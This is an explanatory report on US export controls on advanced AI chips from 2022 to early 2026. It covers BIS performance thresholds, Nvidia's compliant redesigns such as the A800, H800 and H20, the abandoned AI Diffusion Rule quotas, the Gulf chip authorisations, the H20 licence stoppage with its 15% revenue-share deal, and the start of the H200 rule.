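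The letter also required Nvidia to get a licence for any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022). Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of sales were at risk that quarter. The letter did not cap how many A100s Nvidia could sell. Because the requirement applied only to chips that met both criteria, a chip as powerful as the A100 but with slower connections could fall outside it.

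### October 2022: a line with two conditions

BIS extended the controls to every seller on 7 October 2022, in a package it announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The new entry 3A090 covered only chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800, on the measure BIS later refined into TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data speed mattered because large models are trained across many chips, which must constantly share results.

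For most Chinese buyers, BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for chips that met both conditions. Sellers needed no licence for other chips unless the buyer or its intended use fell under a separate restriction, such as the Entity List or the rules on military users.

Nvidia responded by reducing the connection speed. Its A800 had the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similar modification of the H100. Both chips were above the performance threshold, the A800 narrowly and the H800 by a wide margin, but Nvidia could sell any number of them to an unlisted civilian buyer.

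| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required | Licence required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence required |
| H100 | about 15,830 | 900 | Licence required | Licence required |
| H800 | about 15,830 | 400 | No licence | Licence required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

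### October 2023: a lower line and another redesign

A year later BIS dropped the condition on connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement. It kept the performance threshold of 4,800 and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the threshold, and connect them in the buyer's data centre.

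BIS also created a second tier for somewhat weaker chips. A data-centre chip could fall into this tier if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller could notify BIS of a planned sale of these chips to China and use a licence exception if BIS did not object. This let BIS examine such sales one at a time, but the rule set no annual cap.

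Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP was 2,368, which is 32 points below 2,400. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gave it a density of about 2.9, below 3.2. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35. Because TPP doesn't count memory, it understates how useful the H20 was for running finished models.

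### Sales below the line

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in February 2024 that the company had received no licences to ship restricted products to China. It had begun shipping alternatives that did not need a licence. For Nvidia, the presumption of denial had so far worked as a ban, so there were no licensed sales for which BIS could set a quantity.

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, still grew, from $5.8 billion in the financial year to January 2023 to $10.3 billion the following year and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual reports. These totals include gaming cards and other products, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the A800, H800 or H20. They are also weak evidence of what Nvidia would have sold without the controls, since worldwide demand for its chips rose much faster over the same period.

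In July 2024, the Financial Times reported a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China over the following months, as part of sales worth about $12 billion that year. A million H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, the same as about 150,000 H200s at 15,832 each. Nvidia could sell the H20s without a licence, but BIS would probably have refused a licence for even a few H200s.

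The threshold applied to each chip separately, so the rule did not limit how many H20s a buyer could receive in total. In its 2024 review, BIS called "setting clear lines based on technological capabilities" more durable and effective than relying only on particular companies and case-by-case reviews. Exporters could work out for themselves which chips they could sell, and BIS did not have to estimate demand or judge thousands of orders. But Nvidia could also design chips to comply with the thresholds, and each time BIS set them, the company had a new product for China within months.

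To restrict a chip that was already below the export-control threshold, BIS had to change the threshold or write to the seller. It wrote to the sellers in April 2025, when it introduced licence requirements for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, as Mathew (2025) reported in *US issues export licensing requirements for Nvidia, AMD chips to China*.

Suppliers were already selling to Huawei when BIS began licensing those sales. BIS let them continue selling 4G chips and laptop processors, refused most 5G products, and revoked some licences when its policy hardened. The licences specified quantities, but companies had estimated them so generously that the choice of products probably restricted sales more than the quantities did. BIS had no existing licensed sales of AI chips to adjust. Through the end of 2024, it refused to license chips above its performance threshold and let Nvidia and its customers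 decide how many of the less powerful chips were sold.

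## 2025: country quotas for AI chips and the deals that replaced them

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, to limit how much AI computing power most countries could buy under licence. It is the only US attempt to set such limits in advance for most of the world. BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025 and began to negotiate quantities with individual governments and companies.

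### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips, those in the top tier of entry 3A090, to any country. A buyer's chance of getting them depended on where it was located and headquartered. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides the world as follows.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 places, including the UK, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Companies based there could use a licence exception; BIS would presume approval for other sales |
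| Middle group | All countries in neither of the other groups | BIS would presume approval up to a total for each country, then refuse |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, plus Macau | BIS would presume denial |

In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) counted more than 120 countries in the middle group. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were on the list of close allies, and the rest, including NATO members Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group.

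The rule was meant to limit adversaries' access to the means of building advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It kept the existing presumption of denial for China. The limits on the middle group addressed the risk that China might get chips, or the use of them, through a third country. BIS also introduced controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced unpublished AI models.

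### What 790 million TPP would buy

BIS gave each country in the middle group the same allotment, 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,832, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives a similar figure of roughly 50,000. BIS probably began with a round number of chips and converted it to TPP. Its limits for data-centre companies, described below, are exact multiples of 15,825 TPP. The first, 633 million, is 40,000 times that number. At 15,825 TPP per chip, 50,000 chips come to 791 million TPP, which rounds to 790 million.

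Because BIS set the allotment in TPP, a faster chip would use up more of it. For example, Nvidia advertises 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, without sparsity, for each graphics processor in the GB300, the chip in the Gulf deals of 2025. That gives each processor a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 49,900 |
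| A chip at 21,000, the ceiling in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | about 37,600 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | about 13,200 |

TPP is an imperfect way to compare old and new chips, because the EAR calculate it using whichever number format gives the highest result. The GB300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits it performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second, 2.5 times as many as the H100, but it would have used up 3.8 times as much of a country's allotment. A country that used its whole allotment on GB300s would have had about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that bought only H100s.

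The allotment also did not depend on population or demand. Malta, with about half a million people, could import as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. For most small countries, 49,900 H100s would have been far more than anyone planned to buy, so the limit would mainly have affected large countries and those that wanted to host data centres for foreign customers.

### How BIS would have counted

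This rule introduced the requirements to attach a purchase order and state the order's total TPP. Sellers also had to file a separate application for each country with an allotment. BIS would then add up the TPP it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025, excluding earlier exports.

Once a country had used up its allotment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would switch from a presumption of approval to a policy of denial. Buyers in the same country would have competed for one total, which gave each of them a reason to order early. BIS planned to announce on its *Advanced Compute Resources* web page whether countries had reached their totals. It would review allotments for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

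BIS described the allotment as a limit on installed computing power but planned to measure it by licences granted, and the two could differ. If BIS had licensed 30,000 H100s for a buyer in Poland and the buyer took only 10,000, the licence would still have used up 475 million TPP. That would have left room for about 19,900 more chips, although the country was 39,900 chips short of its full allotment. The paragraph on country totals has no procedure for returning the unused 20,000 to the allotment. Requiring purchase orders would have reduced this problem, which had been severe in the Huawei licences, but a buyer could still cancel an order.

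If a government gave the United States assurances, the rule let BIS raise that country's allotment to as much as double, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s).

### Chips outside the country total

The 790 million TPP limit applied only to chips sold under ordinary licences. BIS created separate allowances for data-centre companies it had vetted, known as validated end users, and chips sold under these allowances did not count towards the country total.

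A company based almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for *national* status, which covered its data centres in one country. The company's chip limit rose every quarter until the start of 2027.

| End of period | Limit per company in one country | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | about 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | about 100,000 |
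| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion TPP | about 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | about 320,000 |

A single approved company could therefore install more than six times its country's basic allotment, and BIS did not limit how many companies it could approve in a country. In return, the company could have no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of embargoed countries. It also had to remove Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese networking equipment from its supply chain, meet US government data security standards, and report its chips twice a year. If the company was based in a middle-group country, the United States also needed an arrangement with that country's government.

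*Universal* status was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally, and covered data centres in many countries. BIS allowed these companies to put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. A US cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in India, and would have needed at least four countries to reach its overall limit of 250,000. Because the limits were percentages of its total, they would have risen as it built more in the United States.

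The licence exception for small orders let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. BIS counted deliveries from all sellers together and treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a company could not multiply the limit by ordering through subsidiaries. But the exception did not cap the total for each country. Thirty unrelated buyers in one country ordering the maximum would have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's licensed allotment for three years.

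The rule thus set no cap on the total computing power a country could import through all routes combined. It gave large buyers a strong incentive to seek BIS's approval as data-centre companies, which meant accepting inspections and security standards.

### The objections and the authors' replies

Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Foreign partners also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Under new leadership, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and argued that it would hold back American innovation.

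The text partly supports the complaint about bureaucracy. Besides the half-yearly reports, approved companies needed an annual security certification from an outside assessor. A company with universal status had to give 180 days' notice before receiving chips at a data centre in a new location. A company with national status needed a new authorisation for every country it entered.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to simplify licensing for both large and small orders. A university that wanted 500 H100s would need only to sign a statement. A US cloud company could get one approval instead of a series of licences, and BIS aimed to decide on that approval within 30 days.

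This argument was more convincing for some countries than for others. Exports of these chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia had required a licence since October 2023, so a published quota with a presumption of approval could have made purchases easier. Exports to Poland had generally needed no licence, so the rule added a licence requirement and a limit. The Polish government, which considered its country a close ally, had to offer assurances to get the limit raised.

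Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defending the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI technology from foreign adversaries. The White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Critics could answer that a country facing a limit would have more reason to look for chips elsewhere. The best reply was that the rule gave approved companies allowances big enough for very large data centres.

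BIS gave companies 120 days to comply. It wrote in the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (FR Tracker, 2025) that the delay was meant to make the change predictable and allow time for comment. It received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS dropped the rule two days before the deadline, so neither side's predictions were tested in practice.

### Abandoned in May 2025, rescinded in November 2026

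On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and that it would publish a replacement. Although the legal text did not change, the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* described this as a return, in practice, to the regulations in force before January.

The written rules differed from BIS's practice for 18 months. In June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still gave each middle-group country 790 million TPP. The same section contained BIS's new policy on the H200, so BIS had revised one paragraph and left the abandoned quota in place a few lines below.

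In the meantime, BIS made one attempt at a replacement. It sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for exporting US AI technology.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the department could set the rule aside by press release. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that it was. The department had argued that the announcement was only a first step. GAO accepted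 this for the planned rescission but not for the order to stop enforcement, which was already final and suspended obligations for the whole industry. GAO added that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress or indicated that it would.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, ending the country allotments, the small-order exception and the allowances for data-centre companies. The change is already in effect, though BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule: a licence exception for companies that make or store chips on their way to permitted customers, and the worldwide reach of the controls on chips made abroad with US technology.

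### The Gulf agreements

Chip exports to the Gulf states still needed licences after the quotas were dropped, because BIS continued to enforce the older requirement that covered them. BIS could still decide how many chips to license, but it no longer had a published figure to apply.

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the month his administration abandoned the rule setting country quotas. US companies announced agreements to supply hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 GB300s to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. The main Emirati partner was G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi. The sellers still needed export licences to carry out these plans.

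Six months later, on 19 November 2025, BIS authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The announcement came while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

At 60,000 TPP each, 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP, about as much as 132,600 H100s. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two of these processors, so the total would be double if the department meant modules. The table below compares 2.1 billion TPP with what the abandoned rule would have allowed.

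| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Basic country allotment, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 13,200 |
| Country allotment after government assurances | 1.58 billion | about 26,300 |
| One company with national status, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 26,400 |
| Authorisation for G42 or Humain, November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 35,000 |
| One company with national status, second quarter of 2026 | 2.69 billion | about 44,800 |
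| One company with national status, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 84,400 |

Each authorisation was more than two and a half times the basic allotment for an entire country, but much less unusual compared with the allowance for an approved data-centre company. If G42 had qualified for national status, the old rule would have let it install 35,000 GB300s by the second quarter of 2026 and more than twice as many by 2027. The negotiated sales therefore did not clearly exceed what the Biden administration had been prepared to allow, though it is unclear whether G42 and Humain would have met its security requirements.

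The Commerce Department made the new approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to work with both companies to monitor compliance. The department disclosed little about these requirements. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the specific security conditions to Bloomberg. Outsiders therefore could not compare the conditions with the detailed standards in the abandoned rule.

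The approval allowed each buyer up to 35,000 chips, but it does not show that any had arrived. G42 (2025) described the decision as a move "from planning to deployment" and linked it to Stargate UAE, a computing cluster with a planned power supply of one gigawatt that G42 is building for OpenAI. A GB300 and its share of the surrounding equipment use roughly two kilowatts, so 35,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts, or 7% of that supply. G42 and its partners would need many more chips to fill the site, so the US government has repeated chances to review the arrangement. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it restored the pre-2025 licence requirement to the regulations, so further sales to both countries still need its approval.

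### Published quotas and negotiated quantities

A data-centre developer in the UAE could have learned from the 2025 rule the most that an approved company could install in each quarter for the next three years. Under negotiation, G42 and Humain waited six months after the May agreements to learn how many chips they could buy. Their approvals then gave each company its own quantity, whereas other buyers could have used up a country quota first. Neither system protected buyers from a change in US policy, and the next administration dropped the published quotas within four months of taking office.

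Negotiation gives the United States more leverage than fixed quotas. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, governments knew in advance that offering assurances could at most double their allotment. Without a published figure, US officials can ask for more, and can license some chips while holding back others. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, wrote that the approval followed "sustained engagement between both governments" and listed Emirati investments in US data centres, energy and chip factories. He does not say the investments were made in exchange for the chips, but there would have been less reason to mention them together under a quota with fixed terms.

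The buyer's government gains influence as well, if it has something to offer. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could promise large investments and ample energy. A poorer country would have received the same 790 million TPP as any other under the quota, but now it has no guaranteed amount and may struggle to get officials' attention. It may not need a licence, though, since the older rules covered far fewer countries. When BIS dropped the quota, most buyers in such countries could keep buying these chips without a licence, unless their parent company was in China or another embargoed country. In November 2026, however, BIS began to require licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies. It also required them for chips going to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other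 embargoed countries.

The quota was easier to scrutinise than the deals that replaced it. Anyone could calculate how many chips it allowed, read the security standards and comment on them. BIS would also have published the names of approved data-centre companies, though individual licences would still have been confidential. In the Gulf cases, the Commerce Department chose to publish the buyers and the maximum quantities, but not the detailed conditions. Congress also has less power over negotiated quantities. It can vote to overturn a general rule under the Congressional Review Act, but the act excludes rules addressed to a named party, so it would probably exclude an authorisation for G42 alone.

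The administration has since added a programme for groups of companies that sell complete AI systems abroad. In an April 2026 call for proposals, the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, said that selected export packages might get priority in licensing. The call set no quantities and did not guarantee that BIS would approve a licence.

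## April to December 2025: the H20 licence requirement

In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia was already selling to China in large numbers. Sales stopped at once. BIS granted the first licences about four months later, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia regained few of its earlier sales.

### The letter of 9 April

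Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the October 2023 thresholds. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the chip by writing to Nvidia, without changing those thresholds. In a notice to investors, NVIDIA (2025) said it now needed a licence to send the H20 to China, to the other arms-embargoed countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these countries.

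The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. This made it harder for Nvidia to respond with another redesign. For the H20, Nvidia had cut processing power but kept fast memory and connections, which the 2023 thresholds did not count.

The government said it imposed the requirement because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

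A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that the new licence requirements applied to AMD's MI308 as well as the H20. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that they also covered equivalent products. AMD recorded about $800 million in inventory and related charges as a result (AMD, 2025).

Nvidia did not get a temporary general licence like the one that let some business with Huawei continue in 2019. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company complained that it had no grace period to sell its existing stock, although the previous administration had approved of H20 sales.

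### What the stoppage cost

For the quarter from 27 January to 27 April, NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship afterwards. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter. By the company's estimate, the requirement would prevent about $10.5 billion of sales by the end of July.

Nvidia did not say how many chips this represented. SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecast of a million H20s sold for about $12 billion implies a price of roughly $12,000 each. At that price, Nvidia sold about 380,000 H20s in the ten weeks before the letter and lost sales of about 875,000 in the months after it. The lost chips would have had a combined TPP of about 2.1 billion, equal to that of about 131,000 H200s.

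The estimate of lost sales may somewhat overstate normal demand. Before 9 April, Nvidia sold an average of $64 million of H20s a day. It would have needed to sell about $130 million a day to ship the other $2.5 billion by 27 April. Some customers may have hurried to buy before the rules changed, although companies also often ship more towards the end of a quarter.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for components it had committed to buy, after first warning of up to $5.5 billion. Adding this charge to the lost revenue would count some of the same chips twice, because the charge covers what Nvidia had spent or committed to spend on them, while the lost revenue is what customers would have paid.

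Nvidia told investors in May that the H20 had no market outside China. Over the next three months, however, it sold about $650 million of its H20 stock to a customer outside China who needed no licence, according to its August quarterly report. The sale equalled about 8% of the $8 billion Nvidia had expected to lose. It sold no H20s to China-based customers in that quarter.

The company's total revenue still rose 6% from the previous quarter, to $46.7 billion, because customers outside China were buying its newer chips. The same licence requirement would have done more harm to a smaller supplier that depended on China.

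### Restarting sales

In July, Nvidia and AMD announced that Washington would let them resume sales of the H20 and MI308, according to AP's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*. This assurance did not lift the licence requirement, and the companies still needed BIS to approve their applications.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and that "a select number" of Chinese customers had licences by 27 August. Nvidia had not yet shipped anything to them.

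Nvidia did not disclose when it filed each application, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact waiting times. About 15 weeks passed between the letter and the start of the review, and BIS then granted the first licences within about a month. Under Part 750, an undisputed application should take about 39 days. Licensing therefore moved at a normal speed or faster once the administration had decided to allow the sales, and most of the delay came before that decision.

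The licences presumably limited both units and dollar value, but BIS keeps such details confidential and did not publish a licensed quantity. Nvidia disclosed only that it could ship "certain H20 products to certain China-based customers". In November 2026, a House committee released licence records for AI chips, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes approvals that start in December 2025, after the H20 licences.

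The closest thing to a public figure is Kress's estimate that Nvidia could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if "geopolitical issues" eased. At $12,000 each, that would be roughly 170,000 to 420,000 chips. She may have been counting on licences that BIS had not yet granted, so her estimate indicates what Nvidia could supply and hoped to sell, but is only weak evidence of what it was licensed to sell.

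### A 15% share for the government

As an unusual condition of the licences, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported the agreement on 10 August. A US official confirmed the terms to AP, which also cited a Financial Times report that the companies had accepted them to get their licences. The deal followed a meeting between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* (McKay), Trump reportedly told Huang that he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something.

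Trump played down the security risk by calling the H20 "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with his administration's position in April, when it gave concern about supercomputers as its reason for requiring a licence. The chip had not changed since then, and it was still useful for running trained models.

McKay estimated that the government could collect more than $1 billion a quarter if sales recovered. This is consistent with Nvidia's figures, since the $7.1 billion of H20s the company had sold or meant to ship in the quarter to April would have yielded the government $1.07 billion.

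A payment of this kind can reduce sales without limiting their number. On a $12,000 chip, the government would take $1,800 and leave Nvidia with $10,200. To keep its original $12,000, Nvidia would have to charge:

$12,000 ÷ 0.85 ≈ $14,118

That is an increase of almost 18%. Nvidia warned investors that it might not be able to pass on the full cost, in which case it would earn less on each chip.

The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more chips, even if its security officials would prefer fewer, because its 15% share brings in more revenue with every chip it allows. Under an ordinary licence, the government gains no revenue from a larger quantity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless presented the deal as a model for other exporters of sensitive technology, according to Fortune (2025).

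In August, Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" that the government would receive 15% of revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring this. In its next quarterly report, in November, Nvidia changed the figure to "15% or more" and applied it to licensed sales of its products in general, though there was still no regulation.

### Can the government charge for a licence?

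Critics raised two legal objections, one under ECRA and one under the Constitution. ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Thea Kendler, a former senior BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

The government's best answer to the ECRA objection is probably that BIS processed the applications without charge and the companies separately agreed to share their later revenue. But if the companies had to agree before they could get a licence, as the Financial Times reported, a court might see little difference between the revenue share and a fee. Jeannette Chu of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, asked whether the arrangement was part of the licensing process that the April letters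 had begun, a question that would matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

The constitutional objection rests on the clause "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not rule out user fees, which pay for a government service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government could not collect a harbour charge on exports set at 0.125% of cargo value, because cargo value was a poor measure of the harbour services a shipper used.

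A 15% share of revenue looks even less like a user fee, because BIS does not do more work on an application when the chips cost more. The State Department charges arms manufacturers an annual fee, but Tom's Hardware points out that Congress authorised it and that it does not depend on the value of sales. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, concluded that Nvidia and AMD would in effect be paying an export tax, although neither the companies nor the administration called it one.

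Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan and distributes many of its products from Hong Kong. The government could also argue, therefore, that the clause does not apply to an H20 that never passed through the United States, because nobody exported it "from any State". The objection under ECRA would remain, because ECRA bars fees for any licence application.

In August 2025 the White House said the legality and mechanics of the deal were "still being ironed out". No court had ruled on the arrangement by the end of that year. The companies that would make the payments had the clearest grounds to sue, but they needed the same government to approve their future licences. For the H200, the administration later turned to a tariff on chips entering the United States.

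### Beijing's response

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to discuss concerns that someone could track H20s or switch them off remotely. US officials were just starting to review the licences. Nvidia said the Chinese government's questions were discouraging customers, and blamed them on proposals by members of the US Congress to require security features in exported chips. The company denied that its chips contained any such built-in vulnerability.

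On 15 September, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken conditions on how it treated Chinese customers, which the regulator had set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The regulator found that Nvidia had broken them by offering China weaker products, which Nvidia did to comply with US export controls. Under this reasoning, a chip designed to satisfy BIS could put Nvidia in breach of its commitments in China.

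By November, NVIDIA was telling investors that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and had restricted them from buying, importing or using NVIDIA's data-centre chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) describes the policy as a ban on H20 imports intended to favour Huawei's chips, but notes that some experts saw it as a bargaining tactic to get the United States to offer something better. Both explanations could be true, since weak demand for the H20 would help Huawei and put pressure on Washington.

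Very few of the licensed sales took place. Nvidia had earned about $50 million under the August licences by 19 November. The final amount was about $60 million, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report.

| Period | H20 revenue | Licence position |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, all before the letter | No licence needed for China until 9 April |
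| 28 April to 27 July 2025 | About $650 million, none from China-based customers | Licence needed for China, none granted |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | About $60 million under the licences | BIS licensed selected Chinese customers |

At $12,000 each, $60 million would buy about 5,000 chips. Before the April letter, Nvidia earned more than that from the H20 on an average day. The government's 15% share of $60 million would have been $9 million.

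Beijing's opposition is more likely than a small US licence to have limited H20 sales. Nvidia had plenty of H20s in stock, and Kress said it could have supplied billions of dollars' worth. The licensed quantity is secret and could have been tiny, and the unsettled payment terms may have delayed the first shipments. But Nvidia told investors in November that it could not offer a competitive product that both governments would approve. Nvidia was campaigning against US export controls at the time, so it had no obvious reason to emphasise Chinese restrictions if the real problem was a small US licence.

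China still allowed in some licensed American chips. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, several times what Nvidia earned from the H20 under its licences. Beijing may have put most of its pressure on Nvidia, which was by far the larger supplier and the target of both the security inquiry and the antitrust case.

The four months without sales gave Chinese buyers time to look for alternatives and their government time to organise its opposition. It is impossible to know whether Beijing would have acted anyway. Beijing had wanted for years for its companies to use Chinese chips, but they still bought $4.6 billion of H20s in the weeks before the letter.

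### The announcement of 8 December

Nvidia continued to press for permission to sell better chips in China. In August, Kress urged the government to approve chips from the company's newer Blackwell generation. She argued that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy, and that American technology could become the world standard if US companies were free to compete.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. He planned to apply the same approach to AMD, Intel and other US companies. The offer excluded Blackwell and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. The administration was responding to the failure of H20 sales by offering a much stronger chip for a larger share of the revenue. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, which is 6.7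 times that of the H20.

Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that sales would take place "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security". A month later, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what those conditions meant. The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology. In December 2025 the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell, which Nvidia was already selling, and the next generation, Rubin, was due to enter volume production in 2026. Critics worried that China would use the chips to strengthen its own AI industry. For that concern, how the chips compared with Chinese ones mattered more than how they compared with Blackwell.

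Some House Republicans wanted Congress to have a say in chip sales. On 19 December, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The procedure would be similar to the one for arms sales.

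In his announcement, Trump did not say how many H200s China could buy. The announcement also did not change the regulations, so BIS still applied a presumption of denial to the chip.

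## January 2026: the H200 rule and its 50 per cent cap

BIS turned the December announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. The rule gave companies a realistic chance of getting a licence to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. To get one, an applicant had to meet nine requirements covering the chips, the buyers and the supply left for American customers. One requirement capped total exports of each chip to China.

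### Direct exports only

BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Sellers still needed a licence, which BIS could refuse.

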